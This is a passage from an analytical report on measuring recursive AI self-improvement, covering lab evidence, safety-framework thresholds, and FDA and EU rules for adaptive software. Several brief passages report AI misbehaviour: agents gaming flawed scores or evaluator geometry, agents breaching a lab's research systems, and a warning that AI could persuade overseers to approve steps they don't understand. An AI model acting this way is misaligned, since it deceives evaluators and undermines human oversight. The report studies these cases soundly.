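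A system might pass a control that its paper left out, so the census doesn't show that these systems fail to improve. It also covers only researchers who use the phrase. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same coding to 20 well-known works on self-improvement, 18 of them from outside the search. Of the 20, 95% had tested the product at least partly on separate tasks and 25% had audited repeated runs, which is much the same pattern as in the census.

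### The 26 claims of a better improver

In 26 of the 90 studies, the researchers claim that the improver itself got better. Nearly all of them ran some related comparison.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, equal budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, budget not stated as equal | 3 |
| A changing improver against a frozen one over a whole run | 7 |
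| Another comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The new process did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, but only the four in the top row are full swap tests. The other 22 claims may still be true, but more whole-run comparisons would not show whether they are, because the two improvers would still be working on different learners.

The four studies also differ in quality. In one of them, MASS, a single model acted as the agent, its evaluator and its optimiser. MASS improved on tasks graded by model judges, but its results were flat on two benchmarks with executable tests. Shared grading errors would produce this pattern, although the executable tasks may also have been harder to improve on.

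### Results from individual systems

The clearest positive result is from *MetaRSI / RSI2*, whose system can change a model's training data, weights and harness. The paper mainly tested the system on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small language model. In its swap test, which began after one complete round, the updated improver added an average of 7.2 points across four benchmarks in coding, science and mathematics, while the original added 4.9. The updated improver did better on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

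The loop used Qwen itself for every model-driven role, including rewriting the improver, so the advantage did not come from a stronger model. This is good evidence of recursive self-improvement as defined here, for one model on tasks with checkable answers.

The experiment does not support the further claim that the improver's gains grow from round to round. With updates to the improver, the gain per round fell from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth and last. Without updates, it fell from 4.9 to 0.7. The total advantage of updating did grow, to 5.5 points, but after the second round the two improvers were working on different learners, so the later figures can't be treated as further swap tests. The researchers also counted the resources used to update the improver under a separate budget, so the second-round gains of 7.2 and 4.9 points don't show whether the update was worth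 the resources it used.

An older experiment had mixed results that depended on the language model used. For *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores best. They then ran this program on its own code. They tested each new version by having it improve the same simple solution to a puzzle, which was to find a hidden rule in strings of bits when some of the labels are wrong.

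STOP's average scores on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A claim that STOP produces a better improver therefore needs to specify the model used.

The researchers also tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five other problems. It beat the original on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on one logic problem and from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. Because the researchers had picked a good improver, these figures show what the method can produce rather than what it usually produces. Zelikman and colleagues don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, since the language model never changed. They also note that an improver that is better at other tasks may not be better at improving itself.

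AIDE² is less recursive than its description suggests. Srikanth and colleagues let it rewrite a research agent for eight days, and the agent's score on the selection tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778. But the agent proposing the rewrites, a production agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years, stayed the same throughout. In this report's terms, the main run had a fixed improver and a changing learner.

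Only the later swap test compared a discovered agent with that production agent as improvers, and the final scores, 0.780 and 0.782, were too close to show which was better. Srikanth and colleagues claim only that the discovered agent showed no obvious loss of ability as an improver. That is still notable, given how much human work went into the production agent.

The main run supports the claim of a better product much more strongly, because the final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on four outside benchmarks. The final agent also exploited flawed measurements less often. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent raised its visible score without a matching real gain fell from 55% to 32%. The rise in the selection score is harder to interpret, because one of the agent's accepted changes patched a scoring script that had been failing every test case whenever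 a single case failed. The repair was sensible, but it may account for some of the rise, which is another reason to rely on the outside benchmarks.

The evidence from robots is weaker so far. Luo and colleagues found physical studies in which robots behaved better, learned later tasks more easily or used a better learning procedure. Some systems also changed the knowledge or tools used to revise that procedure, but none of the studies isolated a gain from recursion. Isolating one is hard on physical robots because each trial takes robot time and causes wear, so the second improver tested may start with a robot in slightly different condition.

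A robot system's evaluator can also count the wrong behavior as success. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a system that accepted new skills only after several tests, including a held-out task. It never succeeded at the target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator counted a reach as successful anywhere inside a sphere, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

### What the laboratories measure

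The largest AI laboratories instead offer evidence about how much of their own work AI now does. Nobody can run a full swap test on a laboratory because that would require two copies of its staff, computers and models.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. It is conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote.

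This is strong evidence that AI does most of the coding. It leaves untested whether the process of making better models has improved.

Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Either number would support a claim of higher productivity, but neither shows that each new model speeds up the development of the next by more than the last did.

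A less famous result in the same document is closer to a swap test. Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

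The models started from the same code, so an easier starting point can't explain the difference. The result supports the claim that later models are better at one job within AI development. It doesn't show that Claude improved itself, since people directed the development of the newer model. It also doesn't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

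OpenAI counted completed research tasks as well as lines of code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

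The rise from 23% to 46% supports the claim that OpenAI's agents do more of this work unaided, but part of it could come from a change in the mix of tasks. For example, if agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, and monitoring rose from 5% of the tasks to 43%, the overall rate would go from 23% to 46% even if the agents had not improved. Measuring both rates on the same set of tasks would rule this out.

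The figure also does not show how much faster OpenAI's research goes. The company had reported earlier, in September, that experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that available computing power had also grown substantially, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in at least once.

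Anthropic said in June that people were still better than AI at choosing what to study, which none of these figures measures. It tested this ability on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, so shared preferences may have raised the models' scores.

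A more direct test would give several models and human experts the same open-ended research problem. Each would design the experiments and draw the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on an equal budget for each. Better results would reflect better planning rather than faster coding.

Even a clear win for the newest model would show only that it plans well on a problem someone else chose. It would not show whether the model could pick the most important problems, or whether its choices would lead to a successor that plans even better.

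### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Laboratories also publish safety frameworks that specify when a model's capabilities require stronger precautions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set thresholds for AI that contributes to AI research. Some thresholds are based on the work that AI can do, and others on the speed of progress.

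| Framework | Work that AI can do | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, relative to 2024; at the highest level, act as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher | Two years of average progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, within one year |
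| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate because of AI's help |

Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026, but the older wording is useful because it included a number. It measured progress in effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more computation. The company estimated that this grew about 35-fold a year on average, so two years of growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

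A laboratory can test the thresholds for work by giving models research tasks, comparing their results with people's, and asking staff how much the models help them. OpenAI's 46% is relevant but doesn't establish whether its agents match a mid-career engineer, because an assistant that needs occasional help can still be very useful. Testing the thresholds for speed requires records of how capable each successive model was and when the laboratory finished it.

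None of these thresholds requires a swap test. A laboratory might cross Anthropic's threshold for speed by buying far more chips while using the same improver. An improver could also get better without crossing any threshold, if slow training runs or human code review held up progress. These would be serious faults in a test of recursion, but the frameworks exist to manage danger, and very fast progress leaves less time to find a model's flaws, whatever its cause.

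### Whether safety decisions can wait for a controlled test

A large laboratory might complete a controlled demonstration of recursive self-improvement too late for it to be useful. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to develop a model. To compare its old and new research agents properly, it would have to develop two successors from the same starting point, one with each agent. That would take six months and twice the computing power, and by the end both agents would be out of date.

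A precaution also requires less proof than a scientific claim. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if progress is accelerating, it is worth having once the chance of acceleration exceeds 2%, even though no journal would accept a claim with so low a chance of being true.

People may also lose the ability to intervene before anyone has proof of recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, accepts that outsiders have less direct evidence for it than for AI's threat to cybersecurity. But he warns that people could keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe.

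Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI has also paused some training without any proof of recursive self-improvement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company found that AI agents had breached its research systems, and on 20 July it switched off one of its training services. Part of the training of its newest models did not resume for two weeks.

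Weak indicators can mislead in both directions. The eightfold rise in merged code overstates the speedup, while falling gains per round, as in MetaRSI, can occur even when the improver has got better. A laboratory that halted whenever such a figure moved might stop unnecessarily or continue when it should stop. Developers also need better measurement to make any joint decision. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Rival companies are unlikely to accept a trigger that only one of them can calculate.

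The argument for acting early is convincing for precautions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as tighter security or closer monitoring of agents. A long halt is more disruptive and needs other laboratories to cooperate, so it requires better evidence, though not a controlled comparison of whole models. Smaller tests could provide some of that evidence sooner. Anthropic already gives each new model the same training code to speed up. If it also kept the budget constant, repeated the test and let outsiders check the results, it would have a regular swap test for one part of AI development.

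## Medical devices: locked software, continuous learning and planned changes

The maker of a US medical device has less freedom than an AI laboratory, which can choose its own tests and change them later. The maker must apply to the FDA again for significant changes to AI software unless the two have agreed in advance what may change and which tests each new version must pass. The FDA proposed these agreements in 2019. The AI software it had authorised by then was typically frozen before sale, and the agency needed terms to distinguish that software from products that would keep changing.

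### Locked and adaptive

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and "does not change with use". The agency's glossary uses the same two conditions. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined two-stage learning process. The algorithm first learns how to change, for example from new cases, and then the new version goes into use.

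Version A of the head-scan software is clearly locked and version D is clearly adaptive. Other designs are harder to place.

A language model with frozen weights may still choose its words with some randomness. For one description of a patient's symptoms, it might recommend an urgent scan in 80% of runs and a routine scan in 20%, so two runs would disagree 32% of the time. The model is neither locked, because the same input can give different outputs, nor adaptive, because it has no learning process. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, acknowledges that makers may intend such products to give variable outputs for the same inputs.

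A tester can still find out whether this model has changed by comparing how often it gives each answer. If it recommends an urgent scan in 800 of 1,000 runs in January and 790 of 1,000 in June, chance can explain the difference, but a drop to 650 would mean something has changed.

Version B resets its alarm threshold every month, so a scan that scores 0.55 may set off an alarm in March but not in April. This means the software isn't locked, and it is adaptive if the monthly formula counts as a learning process. The FDA's term "adaptive" would then cover both a device that changes one number and a device that rewrites millions of weights.

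The definition is useful only if "input" means the information about the current case. If last month's scores also counted as input, the maker of version B could argue that it is locked, because the same scan with the same scores always gets the same answer. By that reasoning, version D would be locked too, because its answers follow from its original weights and every scan it has learned from.

On that reading, the case includes a patient's own earlier scan but not notes on other patients. A frozen model that uses such notes, like the clinical assistant with its error notes, therefore isn't locked.

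| Product | Same input, same result? | Unchanged by use? | FDA's 2019 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen image model | Yes | Yes | Locked |
| Frozen language model with random output | No | Yes | Neither |
| Self-tuning threshold | Not from month to month | No | Adaptive, if the formula counts as learning |
| Frozen model with notes on other patients | Not once the notes change | No | Adaptive, if writing notes counts as learning |

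A changed model can also give the same outputs as before. Suppose engineers retrain the head-scan model and it raises the same alarms on 1,000 test scans. The weights are different, and the two versions may disagree on the next scan. To show that a model is unchanged, a maker should compare the model files as well as the outputs.

These labels matter much less now than they did in 2019. In later guidance the FDA uses "locked" loosely, for devices that makers update about once a year or less. Whether a maker has to apply again depends on how much the change could affect safety or effectiveness, and on whether the FDA has already authorised the change.

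### The legal basis for planned changes

A maker must normally submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The 2019 paper noted that a different approach might need new legislation, and Congress passed that legislation in December 2022. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a maker skip the new application if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has authorised. The FDA may require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended as it changes.

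The FDA authorises the plan together with the device by one of three routes. In a 510(k) application, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for devices with the highest risk.

The FDA's detailed recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025. The 2025 edition keeps the same three parts for a plan: the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the new edition covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need an application.

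The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. The FDA says that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and that it could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

Section 515C also limits how far changes can build on one another across products. A rival that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one changed later under the plan. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

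### What a plan contains

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that this part contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes may improve performance, extend the software to new data sources such as another make of scanner, or adapt it to a particular group of patients, but they must all stay within the device's intended use.

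The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change, from collecting and labelling data to retraining, testing and releasing the update. The maker has to fix the acceptance criteria in advance so it can't lower them after seeing a disappointing result. The FDA recommends keeping test data away from developers and generally collecting it from different hospitals than the training data. If the maker plans to reuse test data, the FDA asks it to explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about the data.

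The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then of all the changes together, because two changes that are harmless on their own may interact badly. For example, one update might make the head-scan software more cautious about faint bleeds while another adds a scanner that produces fainter images.

The maker must update the label as the software changes. The FDA recommends telling users that the device has a plan for changes, what the maker has changed so far, what data it used and how the current version performs. The label should leave out changes the maker has planned but not made, since a hospital might otherwise rely on a feature its version lacks.

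The FDA's hypothetical examples show where a plan stops.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity after retraining | Finding collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |
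| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the plan's |
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |

The X-ray software needs a new application even though it finds collapsed lungs as reliably as it finds misplaced tubes. The FDA agreed to a change in how well the software does its existing job, and that agreement doesn't cover a different job, however well the software does it. In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, but the maker couldn't carry it out by the agreed method.

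### One change from data to release

The intensive-care monitor shows how a plan works. It analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants fewer false alarms. In the FDA's version of the example, the plan requires a significant fall in false alarms and sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. The figures below are invented and assume a margin of 3 percentage points.

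The maker starts work on an update at the point set in the plan, perhaps once it has recordings from 5,000 new patients. Clinicians use the plan's method to label when patients became unstable. Engineers retrain the model on some of the recordings, while a separate team keeps recordings from other hospitals for the test.

The test has 4,000 stable periods and 1,000 episodes of instability. Retraining reduces false alarms from 20% of the stable periods to 15%, a far larger drop than chance would explain. The original device detects 900 of the episodes and the retrained one detects 895. The retrained device detects 35 episodes that the original missed, but misses 40 that the original detected.

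Sensitivity has therefore fallen by half a point, from 90% to 89.5%. The maker also has to allow for chance. The standard error of the difference is roughly

√(35 + 40) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0087

or 0.87 percentage points. At the usual one-sided 95% level, the true loss could be as large as 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.87, or 1.9 points. This is less than 3, so the change passes. With only 200 episodes and the same proportions, the possible loss would be 3.7 points and the change would fail. A maker that wants to use its plan therefore needs enough test cases as well as a good model.

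Whether an update passes also depends on which version it is compared with. Suppose an earlier update had raised sensitivity to 93%. The new version would be 3.5 points worse than the one in hospitals but would still pass, because the margin in this example applies only to the original device. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA recommends testing against both the original and the last modified version. A plan should set a margin for each comparison, because a margin against the last version alone would permit bio-creep, the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

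If the new version fails testing, the maker must record the failure and withhold that version. The FDA allows a retest if the maker traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. This is reasonable, but a maker could abuse it by retesting a bad version until it passes by luck.

Once an update passes, the maker revises the labelling, tells users what has changed and documents the update in its quality system, the set of procedures it must follow in designing and making devices. It can then release the new version without the FDA's approval, and it monitors that version in hospitals. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for restoring an earlier version.

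### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA uses "automatic update" for changes to an AI model that software makes without human input, which it also calls continuous learning. This differs from everyday use, in which a phone that installs new software overnight updates automatically even though engineers wrote and approved the software. If any step needs a person to act, review or decide, the FDA calls the change manual. When a system retrains itself every night but waits for an engineer's approval, the update is therefore manual, and this report classes it as retraining under human control.

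The FDA will consider plans that include automatic changes, though it notes that they add complexity. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency early.

Boundaries are easy to write for version B. Its maker could keep the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, limit each monthly move to 0.05, and test the software at both ends of the range. Version D has no such range to test, so its maker would have to set limits on performance. Enforcing those limits requires a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses.

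Version E would be hard to fit into a PCCP, because the modification protocol fixes the retraining method and version E rewrites that method. Each rewrite would depart from the plan unless the plan listed the alternative methods and how to test them, and changing the plan generally requires a new application. A PCCP can therefore allow changes to the learner, but only limited changes to the improver.

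Plans can also allow versions to differ between hospitals. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the label should describe the version each site has. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the software for particular sites and installs the new model only there. StarFish Medical, which advises device makers, reports that the August 2025 edition still requires makers to specify whether changes are global or local, and automatic or manual.

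Local versions are difficult to test because each hospital has fewer patients. If a hospital has 50 relevant cases and the software's true sensitivity is 90%, the standard error of the sensitivity estimate is 4.2 percentage points. The maker could add cases from similar hospitals, but relying more on them would reveal less about how the software performs locally.

### Which devices have plans, and which learn

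The FDA's public database has a field that shows whether a device has a plan. The field is "No" for MR Contour DL, radiotherapy software from GE HealthCare that the agency cleared in April 2025. Devices with plans can be counted from these entries, but the total would not be the number of devices that learn in use, because "Yes" applies both to software that its maker retrains once a year and to software that retrains itself.

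The trade publication Healthcare Dive, reporting on the December 2024 guidance, described the AI devices then on the market as locked, with algorithms that could not change over time. This is broadly consistent with the FDA's 2019 description, but too sweeping if it covers every device that adjusts itself. An insulin controller that recalculates a patient's baseline from past use isn't locked under the 2019 definition, whether or not anyone calls it AI. The statement is more plausible for image-reading software and similar products built on trained models, though it describes the market only at the end of 2024.

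### GE HealthCare's "self-updating" software

In August 2026, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported on Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which GE HealthCare sells through its MIM Software business. The article said that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) would let the company "deploy future AI model updates automatically".

The software outlines organs on CT and MR scans so that clinicians can plan radiotherapy. Trained staff review the outlines and correct them if necessary. The software isn't intended to find or outline tumours.

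The clearance documents from the FDA (2026), dated March, list five kinds of change that the plan allows. The company may:

- add models for new parts of the body on CT or MR scans
- add models for cone-beam CT, a type of scan taken on the radiotherapy machine itself, from three Elekta systems
- retrain models on better data
- retrain models using network designs that the FDA has already cleared
- test existing CT models on cone-beam scans and release them for that use

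The company makes and tests these changes. When a new version is ready, the company notifies customers by email or through an employee and sends release notes to help them decide whether to install it. In June, GE HealthCare (2026) likewise described the plan as "a framework for introducing future model updates and enhancements". Neither document mentions software that learns from a hospital's scans.

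Contour ProtégéAI+ is a learned system that its maker retrains under human control. Calling it "self-updating" is wrong in both senses, because people develop the new models and customers choose whether to install them. The plan lets the maker make the listed changes without a new FDA application for each one.

Yesil Science is right, however, that the plan makes hospitals depend more on the company's own testing, because the FDA agreed to the tests in advance but won't review each result before release.

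Two of the tests compare the software's outlines with those of experts. The first uses the Dice score, which measures overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the software marks 100 small squares, an expert marks 120 and they share 88, the score is 2 × 88 / 220, or 0.8. The second measures the average distance between the outlines, which must be reliably below 3 mm. In a third test, users rate the outlines on a five-point scale.

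An organ's outline needs to pass only two of the three tests. The same rule applied to the models in the March clearance. Users gave the models' outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, an average score of 2.6; a 2 means the outline needs major edits and a 3 means minor ones. That was below the required 3, but the outline qualified because it passed both geometric tests, which at that stage compared it with an older MIM product.

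For a retrained model, each geometric test also compares it with the most recently released model for the same organ. That comparison alone would allow small losses to add up over successive releases. The plan reduces that risk by also setting fixed limits, such as the 3 mm distance and, for organs the software already outlines, a minimum Dice score based on its published past performance. But under the two-out-of-three rule, a retrained model could overlap less well with the experts' outlines than its predecessor did, fail the Dice test, and still qualify on distance and user ratings.

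The company must also check how much editing each whole model requires, compare results across groups such as age ranges and scanner types, and have clinical reviewers examine the outlines. These checks make a serious decline less likely to go unnoticed, and clinicians can still correct a poor outline before treatment.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK's medicines and devices regulator has taken a similar approach to the FDA's. In October 2023 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for PCCPs. The principles were advisory and did not themselves exempt any device from review.

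Japan changed its law before the United States did. An amendment passed in 2019 created a scheme called IDATEN that lets a maker have a plan for future changes confirmed in advance. When the maker carries out a planned change, it notifies the regulator instead of seeking a new approval. A US maker documents the change in its own quality system and, according to the FDA's guidance, should summarise such changes when it next applies. Being notified of each change as it happens should make it easier for the Japanese regulator to connect a cluster of faults with a recent update.

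*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that on 6 August the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its final document on a common approach to planned changes. The document covers only software, keeps changes within the original intended use and requires each plan to have much the same three parts as a US plan. Countries can still differ on details, such as whether a maker may make minor changes to the plan itself without new authorisation. A company that sells the same software worldwide might therefore be able to release an update in one country while waiting for approval in another.

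### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images, fits less easily into a plan. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, and opened a public docket for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper imposes no requirements. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said the agency wanted an approach that protects patients and advances innovation.

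Those two aims can conflict when a device changes after authorisation. According to the FDA's 2024 briefing, this is partly because the company that adapts a general-purpose model for medical use usually did not build it. Such models may change often, and a device may send its questions to a model that is not itself a medical device.

Suppose a company sells a diagnostic assistant that relies on another firm's language model. When the supplier replaces the model, the assistant's answers change even though its own code stays the same. The company may not know what data the supplier used or which abilities have become worse, so it would struggle to describe the change in a plan written beforehand.

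The FDA could require the device maker to keep using the model version that the agency reviewed. The agency would then have a fixed version to assess, and the model's supplier could not change the medical advice without warning. But known faults would remain, and the supplier might eventually withdraw the old version. Alternatively, the FDA could let the maker adopt a new model if it passes the tests in an authorised plan. Patients would get improvements sooner, but the maker would have to write tests that can catch faults in a model that does not exist yet.

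When outputs are random, the maker would have to repeat important cases in those tests many times with both the old and new models. If a model has a 5% chance of recommending a dangerous dose for a particular patient, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time, and 20 independent runs will still miss it 36% of the time.

A plan must also keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA warns that uncertainty about the limits of a generative model's output can make that use hard to define. After a model update, an assistant authorised to explain pathology reports might begin to recommend treatments, even if no one had asked for this, and a test that checked only its explanations would not reveal the change.

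The safer default is for makers to stay on a fixed model version and switch only after testing the whole device, including on questions it should refuse to answer. Planned updates would still be possible if the supplier gives enough notice and keeps the old version available during testing. If the maker of a device that recommends treatments can't get those terms, it should not let the supplier's updates reach patients automatically.

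## The EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

A diagnostic assistant sold in the European Union must comply with the EU's medical device rules and, from August 2028, probably with the AI Act as well. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Its "high-risk" rules cover AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment. The Machinery Regulation, which will replace a 2006 directive, sets safety rules for machines from lawnmowers to industrial presses.

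Both laws attach duties to software that changes itself, but they use different terms for it. The AI Act refers to "adaptiveness" and to systems that "continue to learn". The Machinery Regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended both laws in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the harmonised standards were late. If a maker follows one of these standards, its product is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then, on quality management.

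| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's definition of an AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| The Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The AI Act's high-risk rules for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Matching AI requirements for machinery | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The omnibus also took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Act's test for what counts as high-risk still applies to machines, but the Commission must write the matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, explains that a maker should in principle need one assessment instead of two.

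The amendments left the AI Act's wording on adaptiveness, continued learning and substantial modification unchanged.

### Whether an AI system must adapt

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use.

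The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, confirm that a system can qualify without being able to learn after deployment. The guidelines aren't binding, but "may" is hard to read any other way. Both the frozen version A of the head-scan software and version D, which updates its own weights, are therefore AI systems.

Adaptiveness isn't sufficient either, because the system must also infer how to produce its outputs. The same recital excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The X-15's controller adjusted its gains throughout each flight, but engineers had written the rule for every adjustment, so it would probably fall outside the Act. The Act's "adaptiveness" is therefore closer to learning in use than to what control engineers call adaptation.

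Freezing a model doesn't exempt a company from the AI Act, but it does avoid a specific duty that applies to high-risk systems that keep learning.

### The duty to control feedback loops

The head-scan software would be high-risk in the EU because diagnostic software of this kind needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. Article 15 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

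Version D clearly has a feedback loop. In the earlier example, its false-alarm rate climbed towards 50% because radiologists accepted four fifths of its false alarms. If radiologists diagnosed half of the scans without seeing the alarms, the software would learn from only two fifths of its false alarms, and the rate would level off at about 17%. This would reduce the loop considerably, though a notified body might still ask why the maker had stopped at half.

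Version C has a similar feedback loop, but the duty in Article 15 doesn't clearly apply to it, since each release stays frozen until the next one. Article 10, however, requires makers to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Version C's maker must therefore check for such biases even though its product doesn't learn in use.

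Finding such a bias may require sensitive data. For example, the maker has to know patients' ethnicity to check whether the software misses more bleeds in one ethnic group. The Digital Omnibus keeps a narrow permission to use such data for high-risk systems when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It also extends the permission to other AI systems, with feedback loops as a particular concern.

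The Act doesn't limit learning to changes in weights. The clinical assistant's notes on its own errors change how it treats later patients, so it should count as continuing to learn even though its model is frozen.

These duties may not apply in full to every product. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other EU product laws already give equal or better protection, and it can then limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including those in Articles 10 and 15.

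### Changes planned in advance

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the maker determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes. This resembles a PCCP for a US medical device, except that the documents' reviewer is a notified body, where one is involved, rather than a government agency.

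It makes more sense to read "determined in advance" as allowing the maker to set limits, because a maker can't know version D's future weights and a strict reading would leave the rule with almost nothing to cover. For example, the maker could document that sensitivity must stay above 88% in every age group, that staff will check this weekly, and that the software will stop updating if it fails the check. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the change would be outside what the maker had planned.

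| Version | Continues to learn? | Can its changes avoid a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| A, frozen | No | It has none |
| B, self-adjusting threshold | Arguable | Yes, within a documented range |
| C, retrained by its maker | No, each release is frozen | Yes, if the maker planned them in the initial assessment |
| D, updates its own weights | Yes | Yes, within documented limits |
| E, also rewrites its training method | Yes | Only for methods and tests already in the documents |

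An exemption under the AI Act doesn't remove duties under other laws. The EU's medical device rules have their own requirements for reporting and approving changes, which would still apply to all five versions.

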